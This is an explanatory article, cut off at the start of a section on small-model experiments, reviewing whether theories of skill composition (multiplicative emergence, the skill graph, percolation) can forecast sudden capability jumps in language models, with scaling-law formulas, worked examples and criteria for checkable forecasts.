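# Can theories of skill composition forecast sudden capability jumps in frontier AI models?

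## What a forecast of a capability jump has to predict

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the passage. Models pick up abilities such as addition and French grammar during this process without anyone programming them in, and developers find out which abilities a model has by testing it afterwards.

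Developers have improved these models largely by increasing their parameters, training text and computing power, and they would like to know in advance what further scaling will do. Often the models get a little better at everything. Sometimes, though, every smaller model in a family scores no better than guessing on a task, and the next size up does it rather well. This is a *capability jump*, a rise from near-chance to useful performance over a small increase in scale, training or time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder to handle than if the ability arrived predictably.

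According to one group of theories, such jumps happen because a capability combines several skills and appears suddenly when a model learns the last one it requires. Whether this helps forecasters depends on what they already know, which is a good deal about one quantity and much less about the rest.

### Smooth loss and uneven scores

*Pretraining loss* is the well-understood quantity. It measures a model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.2}$, or about 11%.

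As models grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write its most common form as

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ the amount of training text. The constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and the two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. One fits the constants on cheap small models and reads off the loss of an expensive one. This takes care. With only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, Lourie and colleagues could see no law at all, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Still, a developer who does the work can estimate the loss of a large model before training it.

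Loss is also a good measure of a model's general ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same data. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 test sets, whatever their size. But this only links scores to losses that some model has already reached, and doesn't establish what score a model with a lower loss would get.

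The gap exists because pretraining loss is an average over all the training text. Du and colleagues note that a model's chance of giving the right answer depends on its loss on that answer, which can differ a lot from its average loss. Suppose sums make up one token in a million. A model could go from hopeless to nearly perfect at them, with its loss on those tokens falling by five units, and the average would fall by only 0.000005, too little to see on the loss curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores follow pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

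Many tasks also need several skills at once. Suppose a cook is expecting twelve guests and has a French cake recipe for four. The cook has to read French and multiply by three. Each of these is a *component skill*, which can be tested alone and is needed for a harder task. Baking the cake is a *composite task*, which succeeds only if the cook applies the component skills together. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a cook who gets each part right half of the time will produce a good cake about one time in four. At 90% on each part, it is about four times in five. Multiplying the success rates in this way is the *product rule*. A maths word problem has the same structure for a language model.

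### The dispute over emergent abilities

The modern argument about jumps starts with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Taken literally, this definition covers abilities that grow slowly. CSET notes that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues clearly meant to include both. In the graphs they had in mind, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random.

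"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The most instructive case for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it in one-shot tests, and its developers suggested that the type of network or its training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a network of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. A forecast that extended GPT-3's flat results would have missed this improvement, and the developers' suggested explanation for those results was also wrong.

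Wei and colleagues thought the threshold could vary between models. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, perhaps because of better data. They also noted that steady improvement can look like a jump if a long answer counts only when every character is right. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would rise.

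In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that doubt into a full objection. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gets a single token right, and suppose that $q$ rises smoothly with scale. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the grader demands all of them, then, treating errors as independent,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx q^{n}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx n(1-q).$$

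For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy $q$ from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises whole-answer accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to the change in $q$. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the curves calculated by assuming independence have the same shape as the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3 on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of measuring accuracy, the jump became smooth progress. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models had above-chance accuracy, which the original tests had been too short to show. In BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper's conclusion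 is narrower than its title, since they expressly do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

The formula for accuracy is the same as in the cook example, with tokens in place of skills. The objection is therefore compatible with theories of skill composition. In both, performance on a whole task can jump while performance on its parts improves gradually, which implies that a forecaster should measure the parts.

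CSET replies that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. CSET also notes that researchers found the smooth metrics only after they knew about the jumps, and so had not used them to predict one.

Other replies are empirical. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using a continuous measure based on the probability of the right answer. Performance still jumped on both. Du and colleagues got the same result on MMLU and on a Chinese exam, where models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. One continuous metric, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), did improve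 before that point. This doesn't necessarily show progress, because a model that knows nothing can improve its Brier score by assigning equal probability to every answer instead of guessing with confidence.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object to the use of token edit distance as a smooth metric. If a model is asked to add 10 and 11, token edit distance scores the answers 22 and 11 equally, because each has one digit that is off by one, even though 22 is much closer to the correct answer of 21. A continuous metric that ignores how a task works can therefore rise smoothly without tracking progress on the task. The objection is fair for this metric, but it does not show that the ability to add appears suddenly, since a better-designed measure might also be smooth.

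The surviving jump on MMLU may come from models learning the multiple-choice format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good score requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in that format, and that the format produces the sudden rise. If so, MMLU is a composite task, and the component skill that models acquire late has little to do with law or medicine.

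All of these results come from older models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the largest model that Snell and colleagues used to check for jumps on MMLU has 13 billion parameters. They noted in 2024 that their main test tasks emerge in models well short of the frontier. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still introduces the dispute through papers from 2022 and 2023. We can safely conclude that the scoring method can create an apparent jump and that some jumps remain under better scoring. These results don't establish how common each case is among the strongest models of 2026.

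### Whether, when and how steeply

People who ask for a forecast of a jump may want any of three things, and a formula that Snell and colleagues use keeps them apart. They describe a task score as

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where $L$ is the model's pretraining loss and $B$ the score of a model that guesses. While $L$ is above $E$ the score stays at $B$. Once $L$ drops below $E$ the score climbs with slope $A$.

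A forecast of when a capability will appear has to predict the *point of emergence*, $E$, which is the scale, pretraining loss or training step at which performance first leaves the chance level. Researchers define this point differently. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines it for a single test item as the first training step at which the correct answer becomes the model's top prediction. Two forecasters who use different definitions can give different dates and both be right, so a forecast has to state its definition first.

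*Whether* a capability will appear at all depends on whether any model will reach $E$. If $E$ lies below the floor $\epsilon$ in the scaling law, or beyond any training run that someone will pay for, the score never rises. Chance also matters. Zhao and colleagues took a model of half a billion parameters, reset part of it at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, one cluster of copies ended near 0% on MMLU, unable even to handle the format, and another ended at or above the 25% that guessing gives. Measuring loss instead of accuracy still produced two clusters. Near a threshold, then, a forecast of whether a capability will appear should be a probability. CSET also points out that nobody can forecast a capability that nobody thought to measure.

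*How steeply* the score will rise depends on $A$ and may matter most in practice. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, MMLU scores climbed gradually after leaving chance. A forecaster could have predicted the point of emergence exactly and still not have known when the model would perform well. When the rise is gradual, forecasters also get some warning, because the first models to beat chance are not yet very capable. When it is steep, the first model to show the ability may already be good at it.

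### Before and after the first model leaves chance

Forecasting is easier once several existing models have passed the point of emergence, because their scores can be extrapolated to larger models. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting such scores for GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes weaker models, works before any model scores above chance, but at best it predicted emergence in models trained with about four times the compute.

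Under this formula, the earlier problem is much harder because every score equals $B$, apart from noise, when every available model has a loss above $E$. Any value of $E$ below the lowest observed loss fits these data equally well, and so does any slope. The scores show only that the jump has not happened yet. A forecaster therefore needs other evidence, which could be the effect of fine-tuning, a change inside the network that comes before the ability, or the state of the component skills.

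A sharper measurement can also help the forecaster. The metric objection matters here because some models that seem to be at chance are not. A test of 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one in ten thousand. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil that measures the chance of solving each item with practically unlimited resolution. Where this works, small models yield a trend that the forecaster can extrapolate. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, however, a finer metric did not reveal an early trend.

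### What makes a forecast checkable

No result could refute the forecast that "larger models will surprise us." *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most explicit standard for a better forecast. This single-author study trained only small models, so its numbers may not apply to large ones, but its criteria do not depend on model size.

One measure of a forecast is its *lead*, which is how far ahead of the jump it is made, in compute, training steps or time. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting point, and compared two rules for predicting when each would acquire a simple copying ability. One rule used training loss and the other used an internal precursor. Both ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the loss rule gave a median warning of 50 steps and the precursor rule gave 975. The loss rule was in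 effect detecting the jump as it happened, which the correlation alone would not have shown.

A forecast also needs an uncertainty interval, and someone has to check it against what happens. Intervals given with 90% confidence should contain the event about nine times in ten. They should also be narrow enough to act on, since an interval that covers every possible outcome is always right.

A forecaster should also be judged by its false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs where the capability never arrives in which the forecaster predicted it would. To measure this, Howe built runs that could not succeed, either by removing the relevant patterns from the training data or by using a network too shallow for the ability. In one artificial language, the precursor was useful for another purpose, so it formed in all ten blocked runs and the simple rule raised a false alarm in every one. Developers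 are unlikely to train a frontier-sized model that deliberately cannot learn a chosen capability, so evidence at that scale will have to come from tasks where forecasters expected a jump and none came.

Finally, the forecaster must fix the method before seeing the data that will test it. Howe reports one signal that gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed on fresh runs. For large models, forecasters usually substitute a *backtest*, which tests a forecasting method on past data with the later results held back. This avoids waiting for the next model, but it is somewhat less convincing because whoever designs the method usually already knows which benchmarks jumped.

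## Theory: two accounts of how combined skills appear

Two theories from 2023 both start from the observation that most useful tasks need several skills, but they predict very different effects of scaling. In the first, a composite ability appears abruptly when the model learns the last skill it requires. In the second, models handle gradually larger combinations of skills as their pretraining loss falls. Both theories include formulas, so we can calculate how sudden or gradual the improvement should be under each.

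### Waiting for the last skill

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators to combine shapes, sizes and colours. To explain the results, they proposed the hypothesis of *multiplicative emergence*, in which a composite task behaves like a logical AND. The network needs every component skill, so progress on most of them achieves little while one is missing. They suggest that this accounts for part of the nonlinear gains in large neural networks, and support this with a toy model that can be solved on paper.

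Suppose a composite task needs $n$ component skills, and that at every training step the network learns each missing skill with probability $p$. This is like flipping a biased coin for each skill until it comes up heads. The chance that a given skill is still missing after $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$, so the chance that the network has learned it is $1-(1-p)^t$. If the coins are independent, the chance that the network has all $n$ skills is

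$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

Now choose a threshold $P^*$ at which to call the composite ability learned. Solving for $t$ gives the critical time

$$t^* = \frac{\log\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole step. With $p = 0.1$ and a threshold of 50%, a task with one skill takes 7 steps, a task with 4 skills takes 18, and a task with 16 skills takes 30. The wait grows with the logarithm of $n$. On average a tenth of the missing skills drop off the list at each step, so a list four times as long takes only about 13 more steps to clear.

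Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" from this arithmetic. A network with 19 skills can combine them into 3,876 different sets of four. A twentieth skill brings the number to 4,845, so a single skill learned late would make 969 more four-skill tasks possible at once.

They also say the learning curve is much sharper when a task combines more skills. The table shows whether this holds for $p = 0.1$, using step counts that have not been rounded up.

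| Skills needed | 10% chance at step | 50% chance at step | 90% chance at step | Steps from 10% to 90% | Step at 90% ÷ step at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 47.7 | 29 | 2.5 |

Counted in steps, the rise gets longer as skills are added but levels off at about 29 steps, while the flat stretch before it keeps growing. The rise is sharper only relative to that delay. A 16-skill ability goes from 10% to 90% as training time grows by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 22 for a single skill. The 16-skill curve therefore looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis, which researchers usually use to plot scale. Someone watching a single training run step by step would see nothing especially abrupt in the average curve.

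The logarithmic view matches how developers plan, since they set each new model's scale as a multiple of the last one's. But $t$ in the toy model is training time, while the hypothesis is about networks growing in size and computing power. Connecting the two requires a further assumption about how $p$ changes with size, which the toy model doesn't include. Okawa and colleagues compare their work to research on mice and fruit flies, and warn against applying its conclusions directly to large modern models.

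### What the toy model gives a forecaster

$P$ is the chance that a given training run has all the skills by step $t$, not a test score. In the toy model, a single run scores zero until its last coin comes up and is perfect from then on. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many runs. Real training shows some of the same behavior. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined ten runs of each of five Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that some capabilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training.

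Read this way, the model gives a range for when the ability will appear. For 16 skills, 80% of runs acquire it between step 19 and step 48. If the forecaster also tests the component skills and finds that the network has 15 of the 16, the ability has an 80% chance of arriving within 1 to 22 further steps. This extra information narrows the range only from 29 steps to 21. Each coin flip is independent of earlier ones, so a missing skill shows no sign of being nearly learned. If real skills improve gradually, their trends would give more warning than the toy model allows.

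Component tests are better at ruling out a jump. The chance that a model gains all its missing skills within the next 7 steps is about 0.5% if it lacks eight and 52% if it lacks one. The tests can rule out a jump only if the list of component skills is complete.

### Multiplying success rates

In the toy model, a coin that has come up heads stands for a skill the network never gets wrong. Language models usually get a skill right only some of the time, and the product rule covers that case. As with the five-token answer, the success rates multiply, so five skills at 0.5 each give a composite score of 0.03, five at 0.8 give 0.33, and five at 0.95 give 0.77. The same improvement in each skill also adds more to the composite score when the skills are already strong. One more percentage point on each skill adds 0.3 percentage points when all five are at 0.5, and 4 when they are at 0.95.

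This acceleration occurs only when several skills improve together. Suppose four of the five skills have already settled at 0.95 and the fifth is at $x$. The composite score is then about $0.81x$, which is linear in $x$, so it jumps only if the fifth skill does. In the image experiment, the lagging skill was the ability to change colour. In such a case the product rule explains why the composite ability appeared late, but any suddenness comes from the lagging skill, so a forecaster still has to predict a jump in a single ability.

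Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, apply the rule to long answers, with tokens in place of skills. They measure how often the correct next token is among a model's top $k$ guesses, a share they call $\mathrm{RBP}_k$. Across 24 models from four families, for small $k$, the negative logarithm of this share falls as a power of the number of parameters $S$. If a task requires $N$ correct tokens in a row, and every position is independent and equally hard, the success rate is

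$$\left(\mathrm{RBP}_k\right)^N \approx \exp\left(-C\,N\,S^{-\alpha}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. This is an S-shaped curve, and Yue and colleagues offer it as an explanation of emergence in which a larger $N$ sharpens the transition.

Their own formula doesn't support the last part. On a logarithmic axis of model size, changing $N$ shifts the curve sideways without changing its steepness, which depends only on the exponent $\alpha$. For the top guess, the fitted exponents run from about 0.05 to 0.13. Even with the largest of them, going from 10% to 90% success takes about ten billion times as many parameters, and the success rate never gains more than about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. To fit the whole rise into one tenfold increase, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1.3. These exponents describe ordinary text, code and legal documents, and the digits of a sum may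 well improve faster. So a jump is possible, but raising a slowly growing number to a high power isn't enough to produce one; the tokens involved must improve far faster than the average token.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

In the toy model, *independence* means that learning one skill doesn't make another more likely. If 16 skills were all learned at once through a single underlying insight, the composite ability would reach the 50% threshold in 7 steps instead of 30.

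For success rates, independence means that mistakes on one component are unrelated to mistakes on another. Without it, the separate rates don't narrow down the composite score much unless they are high. With five skills at 80% each, the composite score can be anywhere from 0%, if the mistakes all fall on different cases, to 80%, if they always fall on the same ones. At 95% each, it must be between 75% and 95%. The product of the five rates, 77%, is near the bottom of that range.

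*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplication is exact if each factor is the chance of success on a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. Plain success rates can safely replace these conditional chances only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues found that errors within the same run were correlated in records of agents working for up to 50 steps, so the steps were not independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which splits a question about value-added tax into five subtasks, accordingly uses the product as a baseline for comparison, not a prediction. Actual accuracy can be higher than the product when mistakes cluster on the same hard cases, or lower when, for example, handing work from one subtask to the next introduces new mistakes.

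Agents that check their work depart further from the plain product. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that tests each intermediate result, retries after a rejection, and keeps the first result that passes. Let $r$ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, $e$ the highest error rate among accepted results, and $R$ the number of attempts allowed per step. Then the chance of completing $N$ steps with every retained result correct is at least

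$$\left[(1-r^R)(1-e)\right]^N,$$

provided that $r$ and $e$ hold from every correct starting point. The steps need not be independent of one another. In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps and the check throws out half of all attempts, but only 2 in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system finishes correctly more than 95% of the time. With a single attempt per step, its chance would be practically zero. Extra attempts do nothing about wrong results that pass the check, so for such a system the ability to spot errors is itself a component skill, and possibly the one that decides when long tasks become feasible.

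Multiplying success rates measured over repeated attempts can also overstate the chance that a model solves every part in the same attempt. Suppose a model solves each of two subproblems 10% of the time, independently. Over 32 attempts, it will almost certainly solve each one at least once, and multiplying those two probabilities gives 93%. But the chance that at least one of the 32 attempts solves both is only 28%. Liu and colleagues prove the general inequality behind this. A forecaster who uses the product rule therefore has to multiply single-attempt rates first and then account for retries.

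The toy model also assumes that the network never forgets a skill. Suppose instead that it loses each learned skill with a probability of 0.01 per step, a tenth of the rate at which it learns a missing one. In the long run, it will hold any given skill about 91% of the time and all 16 only about 22% of the time. The chance of holding all 16 would therefore never reach the 50% threshold used in the forecast.

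### The cost of combining

The formulas also assume that a network that has learned each skill can combine them. Qu (2026) tested this assumption in *Primitives and Paths*, using three language models with one to two billion parameters. Qu trained the models separately on two operations: moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and adding three to the first digit, dropping any carry. All three models scored 1.00 on both operations. Qu then gave them 150 problems that required two to four operations in sequence, with 64 attempts at each. None of the models produced a correct solution, although the product rule predicts a success rate of nearly 100%.

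The models improved with a little practice on mixed sequences. After 100 examples, they solved 5%, 6% and 55% of such problems per attempt, and after 300 examples, 19%, 75% and 96%. Part of the initial failure may come from the earlier training, since a model drilled on one-step exercises may learn to stop after one step. Whatever the cause, a forecaster relying on the perfect component scores would have warned of an ability the models did not yet have.

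In the same experiment, a forecaster who relied on testing a skill by itself would have made the opposite mistake, ruling out a gain that occurred. Qu trained other copies of the models on the digit-moving operation alone and then on 300 mixed sequences, so they met the adding operation only inside longer problems. These copies scored at or near zero when tested on adding by itself, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. After reinforcement learning, in which they practised and received a reward for each fully correct solution, they solved 17% to 40% of the mixed problems.

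Theory gives some reason to expect that combining skills adds difficulty of its own. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task that alternates facts from the prompt with facts stored in the network. For example, the prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the network has to supply the link between quarterback and football to work out when John plays. A network whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of links, $k$, can represent such a chain. But Wang and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning methods, a standard stand-in for the usual training algorithm, needs an amount of data or computation exponential in $k$ to learn the task from full-length chains alone. If the training data mix short chains with long ones, the amount needed grows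 only polynomially in $k$.

Other evidence suggests that models need little extra training to combine skills once they have learned them separately. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had already learned the component skills needed less than a tenth of the composite training data to start combining them. This fits Qu's few hundred examples. One can account for the extra training by treating "combining" as one more component skill with its own success rate. This rate may already be high in a model trained on a wide range of text, since ordinary text is full of short chains. For a combination that people rarely write about, this skill could be the last one the model learns.

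### The skill graph

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a different argument to conclude that combined skills appear gradually. They take the scaling law for pretraining loss as given and work out what a lower loss must imply about skills, without modeling how a network learns.

They divide all text into pieces of a paragraph to a few pages. Understanding a piece requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a very large set. A *skill graph* shows the skills as dots on one side and the text pieces as dots on the other, with lines joining each piece to the skills it requires. The randomness is meant to reflect how people write. A sentence with an ambiguous pronoun might be about a town council or a football match, so the same grammatical skill appears alongside many kinds of knowledge.

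The loss curve has a floor because even a perfect reader can't know which word an author will choose next. The theory connects mistakes to the loss above this floor, called *excess loss*. The scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, puts the floor at 1.61. By that law, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.50, of which 0.89 is excess. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data bring the loss to about 2.05, which reduces the total by less than a fifth but the excess by about half.

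Arora and Goyal assume that excess loss shows up as wrong answers to simple multiple-choice questions about the text. Their example is a sentence about councilmen who deny demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, followed by the question of who feared it. A human reader is certain of the answer, so a model that gives the two groups equal probability has an excess loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, on that question. The theory requires the average loss on such questions to stay within a factor of about 1.1 of the overall excess loss. Arora and Goyal prove that somewhat artificial questions with a related property exist, but they only assume the link for natural questions, and the rest of the theory depends on that assumption.

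A text piece counts as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least one half. If the average loss per piece is $\delta$, then at most a fraction $\theta = 2\delta$ of the pieces fail. This bound alone doesn't show how well a model performs on individual skills, because the failures could all involve the same ones. If 10% of pieces fail and all skills are equally common, the model might fail completely at a tenth of the skills and be perfect at the rest.

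The random links rule this out. Each failed piece connects to $k$ skills drawn at random, so its failure counts against $k$ scattered skills. For a large group of skills to collect far more than its share of failures, the failed pieces would have to link to that group unusually often. They are not a random sample, and the proof has to cover the worst possible selection. The number of possible selections is enormous, but for large enough $k$ the improbability of such a pile-up outweighs it. Rearranged a little, the condition is

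$$D(\alpha\beta \,\|\, \alpha) > \frac{H(\theta)}{k\,\theta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and every other skill may have at most $\beta$ times its expected share of failures. The left side measures how unlikely the pile-up is ($D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probabilities). The right side measures the number of ways to choose the failed pieces, per link ($H$ is the binary entropy).

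If a model fails on 10% of pieces and each piece uses eight skills, this result guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31% of the pieces that use the skill. That limit drops to about 16% if the model fails on 5% of pieces, or to about 24% if it fails on 10% but each piece uses sixteen skills. More complex text spreads the failures over more skills, so Arora and Goyal expect it to teach skills more effectively at the same loss.

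### From single skills to combinations

The guarantee also extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model has half the loss of an older one, and its text pieces are joined at random in pairs. A pair fails if either piece contains a mistake. Each pair has twice the loss of a single piece, so the bound on failures is the same as it was for single pieces in the older model. Each piece involves $k$ random skills, so each pair involves $2k$, or $k$ random pairs of skills. The same calculation, with the same numbers, therefore gives the larger model the guarantee for pairs of skills that the older model had for single skills.

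This result is Corollary 13. Since a tenfold scale-up roughly halves the excess loss, it doubles the size of the combinations that a model handles as well as it used to handle single skills. After three tenfold scale-ups, the model handles sets of eight skills as well as it once handled single skills. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ ordered sets of eight, far more than any training corpus could contain, so the model must handle combinations that it never saw.

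"Tenfold" here means ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computing power. Each doubling of the number of combined skills requires one such scale-up, and Arora and Goyal describe emergence as slow. Going from one skill to sixteen takes four scale-ups, or about a hundred million times the compute. In the toy model, the same increase multiplied the waiting time by a little over four.

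The two figures don't contradict each other, because the corollary gives a lower bound on ability. Arora and Goyal write that real gains could be faster, and that their theory may leave out mechanisms that speed them up. If its assumptions hold, the theory gives a scale by which models will handle most combinations of a given size. Models might do so at a smaller scale, so a developer can't use the theory to rule out a dangerous capability before then, as they would want to.

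The theorem also guarantees only "most" combinations of skills. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{16}$ sets of four, so a guarantee that covers 90% of them leaves out $10^{15}$. The theorem does not show whether a particular combination, such as the one needed to exploit a certain kind of software flaw, is covered. Models tend to acquire combinations of common skills earlier, which gives a rough order but no dates. The guarantee also applies only to answering questions about text like the training text. It does not cover writing text that uses a chosen set of skills, which researchers later tested with Skill-Mix.

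Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster of real text, such as news, mathematics or computer code. A forecaster interested in one field would need the loss for that field, which the overall scaling law doesn't provide.

### When links merge

A smooth average can hide sudden jumps in individual skills, as in the example of the rare sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model in which the loss is the sum of the frequencies of all skills not yet learned. If a network learns common skills first and rare ones later, the loss falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill in one step. The gradual account therefore describes how many combinations a model can handle, but not whether the model learns any one of them suddenly.

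In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) observe that Arora and Goyal's account has no phase transition, meaning no point where a small change in scale causes an abrupt change in ability, and they propose a graph that has one. In their version, a model learns concepts from text and builds skills on them in levels, with advanced skills depending on more basic ones. Two skills at the same level become linked once they have appeared together often enough in the training text and the model has the prerequisites of both. Nayak and Varshney also assume that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C.

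Under this assumption a model can combine any skills that some path connects, and the theory of random networks describes how such paths form. While skills have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small separate clusters. Above one link per skill, a single large cluster forms and absorbs more and more of the rest. This is the *percolation threshold*, which also appears in the percolation model of Lubana and colleagues. If $c$ is the average number of links per skill, the share $\gamma$ of skills in the large cluster satisfies

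$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma},$$

and a task that needs $m$ skills at that level succeeds with a probability of at least $\gamma^m$.

This is the product rule again, with γ, the chance that a skill belongs to the large cluster, in place of a success rate. At one link per skill, $\gamma$ is zero. It is 58% at 1.5 links, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3. The corresponding guaranteed success rates on a five-skill task are 7%, 32% and 74%, so the rate rises from zero to 74% as the number of links triples. How sudden this rise looks when plotted against model size depends on how fast links accumulate as models grow. In Nayak and Varshney's calculation, links accumulate quickly at advanced levels because each can form only after its prerequisites, and the result looks like a step.

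Nayak and Varshney get a sudden step in accuracy only for a uniform task, whose skills all lie at one level. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so accuracy is an average of many steps at different scales. When the levels cluster around one typical difficulty, the average is a smooth S-curve. When the levels fall into separate groups, accuracy rises, stays flat for a while and rises again. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be a sign of another jump to come, which is a useful warning against assuming that progress has ended. However, accuracy also levels off when no harder group remains, so a plateau alone can't show whether another jump is coming.

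*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the random skill graph to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The required skills must still lie in the large cluster, but the model must also find and carry out each of them within a limited number of steps. A composite ability could then appear without new training, because a user allows more thinking time, and a forecast based only on training compute would miss it.

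### What each account needs measured

*From Approximation to Emergence* sets a sensible test for toy models, that they predict a curve and not merely offer an analogy. For multiplicative emergence to pass, the forecaster must list the component skills before the composite ability appears. The forecaster also needs the success rate on each skill at several scales, to have a trend to extend, and some estimate of how mistakes overlap and how much combining the skills lowers the success rate.

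Qu proposes a way to collect much of this. The forecaster takes correct solutions from people or stronger models and splits them into steps. The weaker model then attempts each step alone, given all the earlier steps. In a separate test, the model receives the first few steps of a solution and must finish it. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time from the beginning and 50% of the time from the fourth step. If it does equally well from the fourth step whether it was given the first three or produced them correctly itself, it gets through those three about 20% of the time. This figure already includes the effects of any overlap in mistakes and any added difficulty of combining steps. A model that never completes the whole task may still finish the last part, so this test can show progress while the composite score is zero. Qu has not yet shown that testing component skills predicts more than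 sampling complete solutions does.

Forecasting with Arora and Goyal's theory requires the excess loss, which nobody can compute from a corpus alone because it depends on how unpredictable human writing is. It also requires the number of skills in a typical piece of text, the loss within the field of interest, and a reference model with measured competence on single skills. With these, a forecaster could estimate the scale at which models will be able to combine most sets of a given number of skills, but not the date when a specific combination will appear.

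To forecast a jump with the random skill graph, a forecaster would have to know the average number of links per skill and how the skills in a task are spread over levels. Nayak and Varshney chose these values for illustration, with 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, and did not estimate them from a real model. Test scores can't reveal the number of links in advance, because there is no large cluster below the threshold. The formula therefore gives no guarantee at either 0.1 links per skill or 0.9, which is just short of a jump.

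## Controlled experiments with small models and artificial data

Researchers who generate artificial training data from their own rules know every component skill in it and how often each appears, which is the information that theories of skill composition need. The networks are also small enough to train many times, so researchers can change one factor at a time and see how it affects the jump in capability.

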